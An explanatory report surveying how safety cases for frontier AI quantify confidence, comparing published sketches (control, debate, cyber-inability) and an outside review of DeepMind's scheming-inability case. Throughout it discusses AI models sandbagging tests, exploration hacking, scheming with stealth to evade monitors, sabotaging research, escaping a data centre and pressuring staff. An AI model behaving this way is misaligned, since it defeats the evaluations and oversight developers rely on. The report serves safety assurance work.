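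Further evidence helps most when it is diverse. If the company repeats the test with the same obvious faults, a poor monitor that passed once will probably pass again, so the second pass has a ratio close to 1 and confidence stays near 60%. Passing a different test of equal strength would raise the combined ratio to 2.25 and confidence to about 69%, provided the two results were related only through the quality of the monitor.

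Sandbagging shows how much a conclusion can depend on the counterclaim. Suppose that an agent unable to sabotage code would fail a test of that ability with probability 0.95, and an able agent doing its best would fail with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 19, so a failed test raises the probability of inability from 50% to 95%. Now suppose there is an even chance that an able agent would fail on purpose. Its probability of failing rises to 0.525, the ratio falls to about 1.8, and the same result raises the probability of inability only to 64%. The conclusion now depends mainly on an estimate of the agent's motives.

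### How doubt accumulates

When a conclusion needs several premises, the doubts about them add up. Suppose a conclusion follows validly from three premises, which the company holds with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. The doubts are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the doubts, 0.17. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bound the sum of doubts, and it holds whether or not the premises are independent. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84, which leaves a doubt of about 0.16.

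The two results are close here because there are few premises and the doubts are small. With six premises at 0.90, the product is 0.53, and the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of only 0.40. Both figures are much lower for large arguments. If every claim needs three subclaims and a side-warrant, an argument four levels deep rests on 256 premises. Even at 0.99 each, their product is less than 0.1, and the lower bound is zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports the same difficulty on a small scale, in a fragment with seven components that each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%.

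In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. They object that both give very low results and largely ignore how the subclaims support the claim. They now choose a rule to suit the decomposition, and illustrate the choice with three subclaims held with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
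|---|---|---|
| All are needed, relationship unknown | One minus the sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed and independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before | Product, with each confidence conditional on the earlier subclaims | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Average, weighted by share | 0.865 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
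| Each independently addresses the whole claim | One minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The third row uses conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 for the later subclaims, and the fourth uses shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. In every row, the assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-warrant. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, the combined figure is 99.5%, assuming the two are independent. Multiplying by 90% confidence in that assumption lowers the figure to about 90%.

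The choice of rule for combining confidences can matter more than the numbers that go into it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The company would have to detect the attack (48% estimated confidence), revise the safety case (81%) and remove the system (56%). Multiplying these confidences gives about 22%, while adding the doubts gives 115%, which guarantees no confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

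The weighted average is less suited to a control case than to hazards that arise at rates independent of the safeguards, such as bad weather and worn parts. If a company divides its case by the routes an agent might use to cause harm, a scheming agent would prefer the route with the weakest safeguards. That route's share of the risk would then grow, and an average with fixed shares would overstate how confident the company should be.

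### The dispute over numerical confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. Another five used theories of evidence that can also represent ignorance, and two used other approaches. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually supported their methods with illustrations rather than controlled experiments or historical studies.

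One of their counterexamples concerns a system that is safe if its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Another has 20 subclaims, 19 strong and one very weak. In many methods the strong subclaims outweigh the weak one, although the argument needs all 20.

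Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. An assessor would reject a hazard list with 0.01% confidence before any calculation began. Even if the assessor accepted it, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of multiplying by the side-warrant would reduce confidence in safety to 0.009%. The very weak subclaim would also fail the earlier check. This reply handles the extreme cases well, but not the intermediate ones. If an assessor accepts 19 subclaims at 0.99 and one at 0.70, and they cover equal shares of the risk, the average is about 0.98. Someone who examined the individual figures could see the weak subclaim, but an executive who saw only the average could not.

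Another objection is that the inputs are subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that estimates may vary greatly between assessors, which makes the inputs to the calculation unstable. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, list subjectivity among the problems that have limited the use of numerical methods, along with difficulties of interpretation, scale and trust. They propose a language in which assessors express confidence in vague but meaningful words, and a program combines these using rules that users can inspect. The frontier AI study used language models in place of experts to supply the estimates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed by Diemert, Shortt and Weber took a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one took a positive view.

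Dependent evidence is another problem, as when the coding company rests two claims on one trial. The shared weakness can also lie in the system itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software that separates tasks in time and in memory. The two kinds of separation are logically distinct, but one operating system may enforce both, so a single fault in it could defeat both. A Bayesian belief network can represent such links, but someone has to know about them first, because no program can derive them from the diagram.

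Supporters of numerical estimates answer that making them improves the argument even when the result is unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby model a software test in which an imperfect reference determines whether each output is correct. In their first version, a faulty system passes 33% of the time, partly because the reference is poor. Requiring a check on the specification used to derive the reference cuts this to 13%. They admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air", so the size of the improvement means little. But the original argument had assumed that the reference was correct, and building the model drew attention to that assumption. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly found that numerical estimates were hard to produce but producing them could improve the case.

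Bloomfield and Rushby recall that words can also mislead: officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to its failure. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns that they could not express as numbers. They advise using the figures for comparisons, such as between two versions of an argument, and attaching little significance to the absolute values.

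A decision to deploy an AI system does depend on an absolute judgement, however. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to include the possibility that the argument itself is wrong:

overall risk = P(argument correct) × risk if correct + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose a control case puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in ten million. Suppose also that the company is 95% confident in the argument, and that the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, some 500 times the figure in the case. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt about the argument, so using the same argument to claim even stronger safeguards would hardly reduce it.

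## Published sketches for frontier AI and how they divide their claims

Most published safety cases for frontier AI are sketches. In a sketch, researchers write out the argument a developer might make, but much of the evidence is hypothetical or left for later. The practice began in 2024. That year, AISI planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on loss of control. Buhl and colleagues illustrated their four components of a safety case with a small inability argument, which divides the claim of acceptable risk into claims that the model lacks each of a list of dangerous capabilities. They said they were not claiming that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

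How an author divides the top claim affects what the rest of the case can cover, because a harm that falls between two branches has no box unless somebody adds one. Of the three most detailed sketches considered here, one first divides the claim by harmful outcome, one by kind of attack, and one by the steps of an argument about training.

### Outcomes, subsystems and interactions

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a six-step framework modelled on failure modes and effects analysis, a method in which engineers examine how each part of a system could fail. They summarise the resulting safety case in GSN.

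1. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including models, other software and staff, and the decision it faces, such as giving 1,000 trial users access through a chat page.
2. It replaces the vague claim that the AI will not cause a catastrophe with a list of unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. It justifies assumptions that do not depend on how the AI behaves. For example, auditors might attack the company's security to test whether outsiders could steal the weights unaided.
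4. It divides the whole deployment into subsystems, such as one AI agent with the programs that monitor it.
5. It argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. It argues that subsystems are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

Clymer and colleagues divide the system into parts in their fourth step. This leaves a gap, because the division depends on a side-warrant that the whole is safe if its parts are. Their sixth step fills the gap by making that side-warrant a branch of the argument with its own evidence.

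Control arguments enter at the fifth step. If each of n subsystems had an independent probability p of causing an unacceptable outcome, the overall risk would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because a developer that catches one attempt will react to it. In their simplest example, the company withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear attempt it catches, until evaluators approve the safety case again. The risk then depends on two probabilities: that some system makes a competent attempt at all, and that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If attempts are independent, the second probability is

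P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose that of every 100 attempts, one succeeds, the company catches 49, and 50 fail unnoticed. The probability that the AI succeeds before it is caught is 1/50, or 2%. The unnoticed failures drop out of the formula because each only leads to another attempt. But the formula may be too optimistic, because an AI could learn from those failures. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest giving the AI a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

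A developer can use a control argument for either probability. It might argue that isolation prevents the AI from making a competent attempt, or use tests to show that attempts rarely succeed. The developer can also use inability and trustworthiness arguments at this step, so one case may use different families of argument for different subsystems.

Control arguments usually don't require the developer to establish a model's objectives, but this framework requires some of that work. The developer has to list the combinations of models within a subsystem that might be working against it and use trustworthiness arguments to estimate the probability of each. It then tests each combination, assuming that the untrustworthy models pursue their best strategy. In the coding-agent case, suppose there is a 10% chance that only the agent is untrustworthy and a 1% chance that both the agent and the monitor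 are. If attempts succeed 2% of the time in the first situation and 50% in the second, the two contribute 0.2% and 0.5% to the risk. Most of the risk then comes from the less likely situation, whose 1% probability is an estimate about the models' motives.

At the sixth step, control arguments become much harder to test, because a red team could hardly train a thousand AI systems to cooperate in taking over a mock company. Clymer and colleagues suggest estimating how much the systems could communicate without the developer noticing, and measuring how the quality of their joint work changes as the group grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They also recommend looking for causes that could make many systems misbehave at once, such as a harmful input that spreads from one system to the next.

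Developers may also attach a probability to each node of the GSN diagram and combine the results into an estimate of overall risk. Clymer and colleagues give one rule for connections they call vertical, where both statements must hold, and one for connections they call horizontal, where either is enough:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The position of two boxes is a poor guide to which rule applies. Suppose two unacceptable outcomes have independent probabilities of 1% and 2%. Either one is enough for a catastrophe, so the second rule correctly gives a risk of about 3%. But Clymer and colleagues describe the probability on each node as the chance that its claim is valid. The claims that the outcomes will not occur have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, and the top claim requires both, so the first rule applies and gives 0.97. Using the second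 rule because the boxes are side by side would wrongly give 0.9998.

Clymer and colleagues address doubt mostly outside the diagram. They rate 16 example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and scalability, and none receives the top rating on all three. They also recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" for evaluators to read alongside the safety case, as a court hears a prosecution and a defence. A risk case resembles the counter-case in Assurance 2.0, but it is a separate document and does not show which goal in the diagram each objection challenges.

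### A template for cyber inability

A safety case for a whole deployment is too large to complete with present methods. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, therefore developed only one branch, the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because its abilities are too limited. They chose CAE because they thought readers new to both notations would find it simpler than GSN.

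The top two levels of their diagram contain out-of-scope claims, which they state but do not defend. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. The second level contains claims about separate domains, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and a side-claim that the list covers every major domain and that the combined risk is acceptable. These claims show readers that a successful cyber argument would establish only part of what a deployment decision needs. They stated the limit on risk in words because a number would suggest more precision than test results can yet support. Buhl and colleagues had used a limit of one in ten million a year in their 2024 example, and Clymer and colleagues had suggested 0.1% over a deployment as a possible threshold.

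Within the cyber branch, a decomposition first separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Conventional attacks are then divided into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI helps a person with some technical background but little knowledge of security to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a junior professional could. Developers need to examine only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system unable to help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for an AI.

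The paper then uses substitution. It first replaces the claim about real attacks with a claim about the model's ability at capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. It then replaces that claim with one about the model's score in a particular test. These replacements need side-claims that the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough, that the pass mark corresponds to the skill of real attackers, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. The paper divides failures to bring out that ability into careless testing and sandbagging.

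In three places they assume that a list is complete without offering evidence. They regard one of these assumptions as logically true, because conventional and novel attacks are opposites and so must cover everything. Their glossary does not quite support this. It defines conventional attacks as using well-understood techniques that have already been observed, and novel attacks as using speculative AI capabilities for unknown methods. A technique that attackers already use but defenders do not yet understand fits neither definition. They recognise at the level above that two acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable one, but the side-claim here concerns only coverage.

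Goemans and colleagues number eight defeaters and place each near the part of the argument it threatens. One is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models would be incomplete. Another is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest remedies for some defeaters, such as help from national security agencies or more cautious pass marks, but for others they say only that a full case should provide one. Because they use the label D8.2 for two different doubts, a developer could answer one and appear to have answered both. The first is that attackers may have better training examples than the testers, and the second is that extra training may fail to reveal a hidden ability.

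AISI called its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* a proof of concept and noted that a full case would also need arguments about the organisation, including its safety culture and staff training. It considered the argument good for systems of low enough capability, but thought that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the pass mark. Small errors in the tests, the pass mark or the assumption that the model is not sandbagging could then change the conclusion.

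### A claim with no argument beneath it

Feakins and colleagues object that claim C2.2 in this template, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, rests on evidence instead of arguments. The template's node-by-node description supports their objection, since no subclaim or argument node connects C2.2 to its three items of evidence. These show that the developer monitors how people use the system and what new attacks appear, that it will revise the safety case if it finds a new risk, and that it can quickly take the system offline.

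Goemans and colleagues describe argument steps only between claims, so the same fault occurs elsewhere in the template, where evidence also supports claims directly. This matters little for lower-level claims. For example, a score report hardly needs an explanation of why it supports the claim that the model scored below the pass mark. But C2.2 is near the top of the case, and its evidence is about procedures. All three procedures could exist as described and a novel attack could still do serious harm.

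The missing argument would have to state that the company will notice a novel attack, decide to act and withdraw the system before the harm becomes unacceptable. The template omits this argument but includes two serious defeaters that contradict parts of it. One is that harm may come faster than the monitors can respond, especially if the model's weights are public and nobody can recall them. The other is that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The three-stage decomposition in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* could supply the missing argument.

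C2.2 also depends on what the company does after release, so it is not really an inability claim. The rest of the template concerns what the model cannot do even without safeguards. This branch deserves close attention from anyone who reuses the template for a control case, because it already relies on people noticing and responding in time.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports the same omission in DeepMind's scheming case, where evidence supported claims without an intervening argument. GSN would allow this. Feakins and colleagues published a GSN example whose top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal by hazardous event, then by controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. At the lowest level, evidence supports the goals directly, and assurance claim points mark where an argument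 about confidence belongs.

### A sketch built on debate

Feakins and colleagues also list *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025) among the published work in this field. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute attempt a trustworthiness argument. They imagine an AI research agent, slightly more capable than humans, that works inside an AI company and might sabotage its research, for example by reporting false results. The company runs the agent in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, receives something like a research paper and then resets the data centre.

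To make the agent honest, the company trains it through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a simulated human judge decides who won, and training rewards them accordingly. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy even when the question is too hard for a person to answer unaided. The case rests on four key claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, in which neither could do appreciably better by playing differently.
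2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the agent is in use, continued training keeps its error rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

The first three claims limit how often the agent is wrong, and the fourth connects that limit to safety. Specific harms therefore appear only under the fourth claim, which divides them into sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre. The sketch develops only the argument about sabotaged research.

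The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A developer would need an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model is not passing up high rewards in this way. The paper offers several ideas for obtaining one but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how.

The second claim depends on comparing the agent's answers with the output of an imaginary process, because people cannot check the answers directly. The process would follow every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge assess each path, which is far too much work to do in practice. The developer must prove that debate approximates this process and argue that the process would reach the truth. That argument requires judges without serious systematic errors. The sketch describes this requirement as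 likely to be among the most difficult parts of the case.

As the authors point out, the fourth claim resembles a control argument. They do not know which errors will escape the judges, so they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that sabotaging a piece of research would take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run, and propose to support this by calculating the expected number.

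A limit on the expected number of bad actions may not be enough if the agent can choose when to take them. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage requires 100 bad actions. The expected number per run is then 10, and if bad actions occur independently, a run with 100 of them is practically impossible. But the average would also be 10 if the agent took 100 bad actions in one run out of every ten and none in the other nine. The developer would need a limit on the number in each run, or evidence that bad actions do not cluster. The sketch also includes a related defeater, that separate runs might coordinate, and the resets are meant to prevent such coordination.

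In the sketch's diagrams, claims are blue ovals, arguments are green parallelograms and items of evidence are purple boxes. Defeaters, which are statements that would make the evidence invalid or insufficient if true, are red ovals. Grey elements are context that a complete case would have to include but that is not argued for in the sketch. One is a separate safety argument about another copy of the system, which advises staff. Another is the claim that using both copies together adds no risk.

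Buhl and colleagues took their notation from the cyber template but added an evidence incorporation step, where the explanation missing from C2.2 would go. They are less strict about decomposition. They require no side-claim for a step labelled deductive, and they use this label even when the subclaims would strictly imply the claim only if reworded. Readers who rely on the label may therefore overlook a gap in the reasoning.

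They consider the argument "not strong with current techniques" and useful mainly for identifying missing research. They used it as the basis for the alignment section of their institute's research agenda.

### Scope and doubt on the page

| Sketch | Top claim | Order of division | Notation | Doubt | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | The deployed AI will not cause a catastrophe | Outcomes, subsystems, interactions | GSN | Ratings, a separate risk case and optional probabilities | One whole deployment for a set period |
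| Goemans and colleagues | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Kinds of attack, risk models, exercises, test results | CAE | Eight numbered defeaters | Out-of-scope claims above the cyber claim |
| Buhl and colleagues | The research agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes | Training, honesty, drift, possible harm | CAE | Twelve numbered defeaters, as red ovals | Grey elements around the argument |

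Each sketch relies on restrictions or oversight at a different point in its argument. Clymer and colleagues treat control as one way to argue about a subsystem, Goemans and colleagues introduce monitoring when addressing novel attacks, and the debate sketch needs an isolated data centre for its fourth claim. A reviewer cannot tell from the name of the argument family how far a case depends on oversight, and has to trace every branch to find out.

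Marking the scope on the diagram has a clear advantage over describing it in the accompanying text, because a grey box or an out-of-scope claim shows where the missing argument would connect and that it was left out deliberately. But the marking does not show how hard the missing argument would be to make. In the debate sketch, for example, the argument for the copy that advises staff would have to address persuasion and blackmail, which the offline data centre does little to prevent.

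The two CAE sketches use defeaters more narrowly than Assurance 2.0 does. They define them as challenges to the evidence or to how well it supports a claim. Doubts about whether a list is complete mostly appear as side-claims. A reader who looked only at the red ovals in the debate sketch would miss the claim that sabotage, malicious code and escape are the only ways the agent could cause unacceptable harm.

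A red oval also doesn't show whether a defeater has been answered. One defeater in the debate sketch is that the model might manipulate its own training, which the sketch sets aside by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman. Another is that training might settle on a solution short of the global equilibrium, and the sketch has no good evidence against this. Both are red ovals, so readers have to consult the text to tell them apart. GSN's cross for defeated elements would help, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives each defeater a status in a table.

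### Reading an unfinished diagram

A diagram can show what an argument depends on, even without evidence. The debate sketch shows that a perfect proof about honest play would be of little use without an exploration guarantee, because training might never have reached the equilibrium the proof describes. Drawing the argument can also expose disagreements while they are still easy to resolve. AISI reported that discussing the cyber template had revealed many disagreements.

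It is harder to tell from a diagram how much evidence exists. Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes blank, one for their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium and one for the claim that small changes in the debate's inputs do not alter its result. They filled in the box for exploration guarantees, but with evidence that nobody knows how to produce, so someone counting empty boxes would miss what they call a major gap.

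The number of defeaters is no better a guide. The third key claim of the debate sketch has none, yet the authors say it fails wherever a few errors could do great harm, because continued training would then come too late. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns against treating open defeaters as evidence that a case will fail. More evidence or better arguments cannot resolve one defeater it lists, that long use of an agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee.

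The most serious omission from a safety case may not show in its diagram. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases, and ask how a developer could know that it has found every relevant risk model or run enough kinds of test. Their template has side-claims for these questions, so a reviewer can at least see where an author has assumed completeness. To find a missing risk model, the reviewer has to study the system and the people who might misuse it.

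## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Outside reviewers are more likely than a safety case's author to notice what it leaves out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found when they examined a case from Google DeepMind. The company had published the case in May 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues on testing models for stealth and situational awareness. Unlike the sketches, the case included test results for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

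### Two capabilities and an assumption

Stealth, in DeepMind's usage, is the ability to get round basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. DeepMind claims that a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, would need both capabilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The case uses CAE. This outline keeps the reviewers' numbering but shortens the wording:

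- C1: Model X, used in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if misaligned.
  - C1.1: To cause severe harm, it would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - C1.1.1: It would need top human-level stealth. (Support: a comparison with human employees under oversight)
    - C1.1.2: It would need at least basic situational awareness. (Support: expert consensus)
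  - C1.2: The model lacks at least one of the two.
    - C1.2.1: It lacks top human-level stealth.
      - C1.2.1.1: The proxy tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires.
      - C1.2.1.2: The model does worse than humans on these tasks.
    - C1.2.2: It lacks sufficient situational awareness.
      - C1.2.2.1: A model that fails the proxy tasks lacks basic situational awareness.
      - C1.2.2.2: The model fails these tasks.

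The proxy tasks are tests that stand in for real scheming. The model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes them and summarises the results. In a stealth test, the model receives a devious objective and must achieve it without raising suspicion. For example, it handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating if an overseer doesn't catch it. In an awareness test, the model must detect that its environment limits what it can do and change it. For example, it may have to turn off a profanity filter before it can write an angry email.

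Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials on eight of the 11 awareness tests, and its best result on the others was 42%. It did badly on three of the five stealth tests but succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, similar to human performance. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level, the point at which DeepMind could no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. These figures support the claim about awareness better than the claim about stealth.

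No test results support the claim that causing severe harm requires stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind reasons that companies have overseen their staff well enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to cause severe harm. The reviewers identify three premises in this comparison: ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders, AI agents will get at least as much oversight as employees do, and AI agents resemble employees in the respects that matter.

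### Inability that depends on oversight

An inability argument is supposed to hold whatever restrictions apply. DeepMind's argument does not, because the stealth an agent needs depends on who is monitoring it, and an agent whose work nobody checks needs no stealth.

Two of the reviewers, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, returned to this point in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where they and their colleagues tried to reuse the case for the fictional company Robot-Corp. They wrote that "it can be argued" that the inability case was really a control case, because of its assumptions about oversight. A customer who buys the model does not acquire Google's reviewers and monitors, and so cannot rely on a conclusion that depends on them. The original review team had noticed the same confusion on first reading, and understood that DeepMind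 had deliberately worded its top claim broadly, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the AI was scheming.

The case is better described as a mixture, because its claims about test results concern what the model can do, while its claim about the need for stealth concerns what oversight can stop. It therefore has the main vulnerability of a control case, but DeepMind did not provide the evidence that a control argument needs. It did not say who reviews the model's work, what they can block or how quickly they can intervene, and it did not report a red team's attempts to get past the reviewers.

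### How the review was done

The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. The team had experience in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case. To guard against the authors' confirmation bias, the reviewers assumed the system was unsafe and tried to show it.

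Each member first read the paper alone and recorded doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then examined the scope of the case, its compliance with CAE and the logic of each step. To check the logic, two members each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team also reviewed the supporting literature, assessed the strength of the test evidence and constructed counter-cases.

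The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They therefore had to supply some things they would normally request, including a definition of severe harm and a model of the system under review. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had never produced this material or had produced it but not published it.

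### Faults of form

The scope of the top claim is too vague. It uses the placeholders "Model X" and "deployment Y", although the evidence concerns particular models in a loosely described internal setting. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether "model" meant the trained network alone or the network with its tools, memory and safeguards.

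The claim is also stronger and broader than the text around it. DeepMind's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable", but the diagram's wording is "could not". The text is about severe harm through scheming, while the claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. Read literally, it would include harm from an AI that openly pursues the wrong goal.

DeepMind's scheming case does not precisely define three important terms: severe harm, top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. DeepMind had described severe harm in another paper as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A concretion step would have given DeepMind a place to set and defend such a threshold. The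 vagueness of "basic" awareness is harder to fix because the choice of tests depends on what the word means, and nobody can check whether the tests cover basic awareness until DeepMind defines it.

The case also lacks side-warrants. DeepMind divides situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and their use, applying those facts to reach a goal, and seeking new information, but it does not argue that the tests cover all three. It also places evidence directly under claims such as C1.2.1.1, without arguing that success at these tasks takes the same stealth as real scheming. The missing side-warrant matters most here because it would link the test results to behaviour outside the tests.

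Finally, DeepMind listed several defeaters and left them unresolved. It called them important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but they could not find an assessment of those risks or reasons for accepting them, both of which Assurance 2.0 requires.

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Filling in the placeholders and adding "through scheming" would take a few minutes, but justifying the use of the proxy tasks would require new research.

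### Lacking one of two capabilities

The reviewers also object that C1.2 uses a disjunctive argument, in which showing either of two things is enough. The logic is sound, because if severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it.

Their objection to the step itself concerns how much confidence it provides. CAE guidance discourages disjunctive arguments because one subclaim alone often gives too little assurance. Suppose DeepMind were 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness. If the two doubts were independent, it could be 96% confident that the model lacks at least one of these capabilities. If the same error could spoil both sets of tests, the figure might be no higher than 80%. Both claims rest on the same kind of test, which sandbagging could affect, so the second claim adds less assurance than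 it appears to.

The reviewers recommend showing that the model lacks both situational awareness and stealth. However, the two defeaters they cite for this, D1.1-1 and D1.1-2, are instead objections to the premise that severe harm requires both. A model without situational awareness might get all the information it needs from its instructions, and one without stealth might cause harm openly if the staff around it supported what it was doing.

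If these objections are right and either capability alone is enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, which would be much harder. With the confidences above, and again assuming independence, the chance that it lacks both would be only 64%. The case would also depend on the stealth results, where the model matched humans on two of the five tests. And if a model can cause severe harm with neither capability, for instance through one bad change that nobody catches, even showing that it lacks both would not be enough.

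### Twenty defeaters and where they attach

Each defeater's label identifies the claim it challenges. D1.1.1.2-1, for example, is the first defeater on claim C1.1.1.2. The appendix describes 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already noted 10. The numbering skips two labels, D1.1.2-1 and D1.2.2-1, so the totals may be slightly too low.

| Part of the argument | Already noted by DeepMind | New |
|---|---|---|
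| Top claim | 0 | 1 |
| Severe harm requires both capabilities | 0 | 3 |
| It requires top human-level stealth | 5 | 1 |
| It requires situational awareness | 0 | 2 |
| The model lacks such stealth | 3 | 1 |
| The model lacks such awareness | 2 | 2 |

DeepMind had been fairly thorough about the weaknesses of its tests and of the comparison with employees. It had noted no doubts about the top claim or the claim that severe harm requires both capabilities, and the reviewers added four about these two claims. Authors may find it easier to question their measurements than the framework that makes those measurements relevant. The labels make this pattern easy to see, which is a reason to attach doubts to particular claims.

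One defeater that DeepMind had noted, D1.1.1.1-3, is that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than humans do, and so need less stealth. Suppose one harmful attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A person with ten opportunities has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while an agent with 1,000 has about 63%. Withdrawing the agent after the first attempt the company caught would lower the agent's chance considerably, but then the argument would depend on the company withdrawing it. The reviewers recommend either lowering the threshold from top human level or strengthening the claim about oversight.

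The reviewers added a new defeater, D1.1.1.2-1, which is that DeepMind assumes effective oversight without evidence. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper. They also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a faulty software deployment. These cases don't refute the claim as written as fully as the reviewers suggest, because Knight Capital's loss falls below their own threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning was about sabotage. But the CrowdStrike crash shows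 that one change accepted through normal channels can do enormous damage, and someone who wanted to cause such damage might not need exceptional stealth.

Another new defeater, D1.2.1.1-2, is that the stealth tests mainly examine the model in isolation, while in use it would work with tools, monitors and human reviewers. Actions that each look harmless could together cause harm, even if the model showed little stealth in a single test. The outside reviewers want DeepMind either to test the whole deployed system or to limit its claim to what it tested. They somewhat overstate the isolation, since according to *Gemini 2.5* the tests used supporting software that helped the model reason, reflect and plan, although that software was not the system employees would use.

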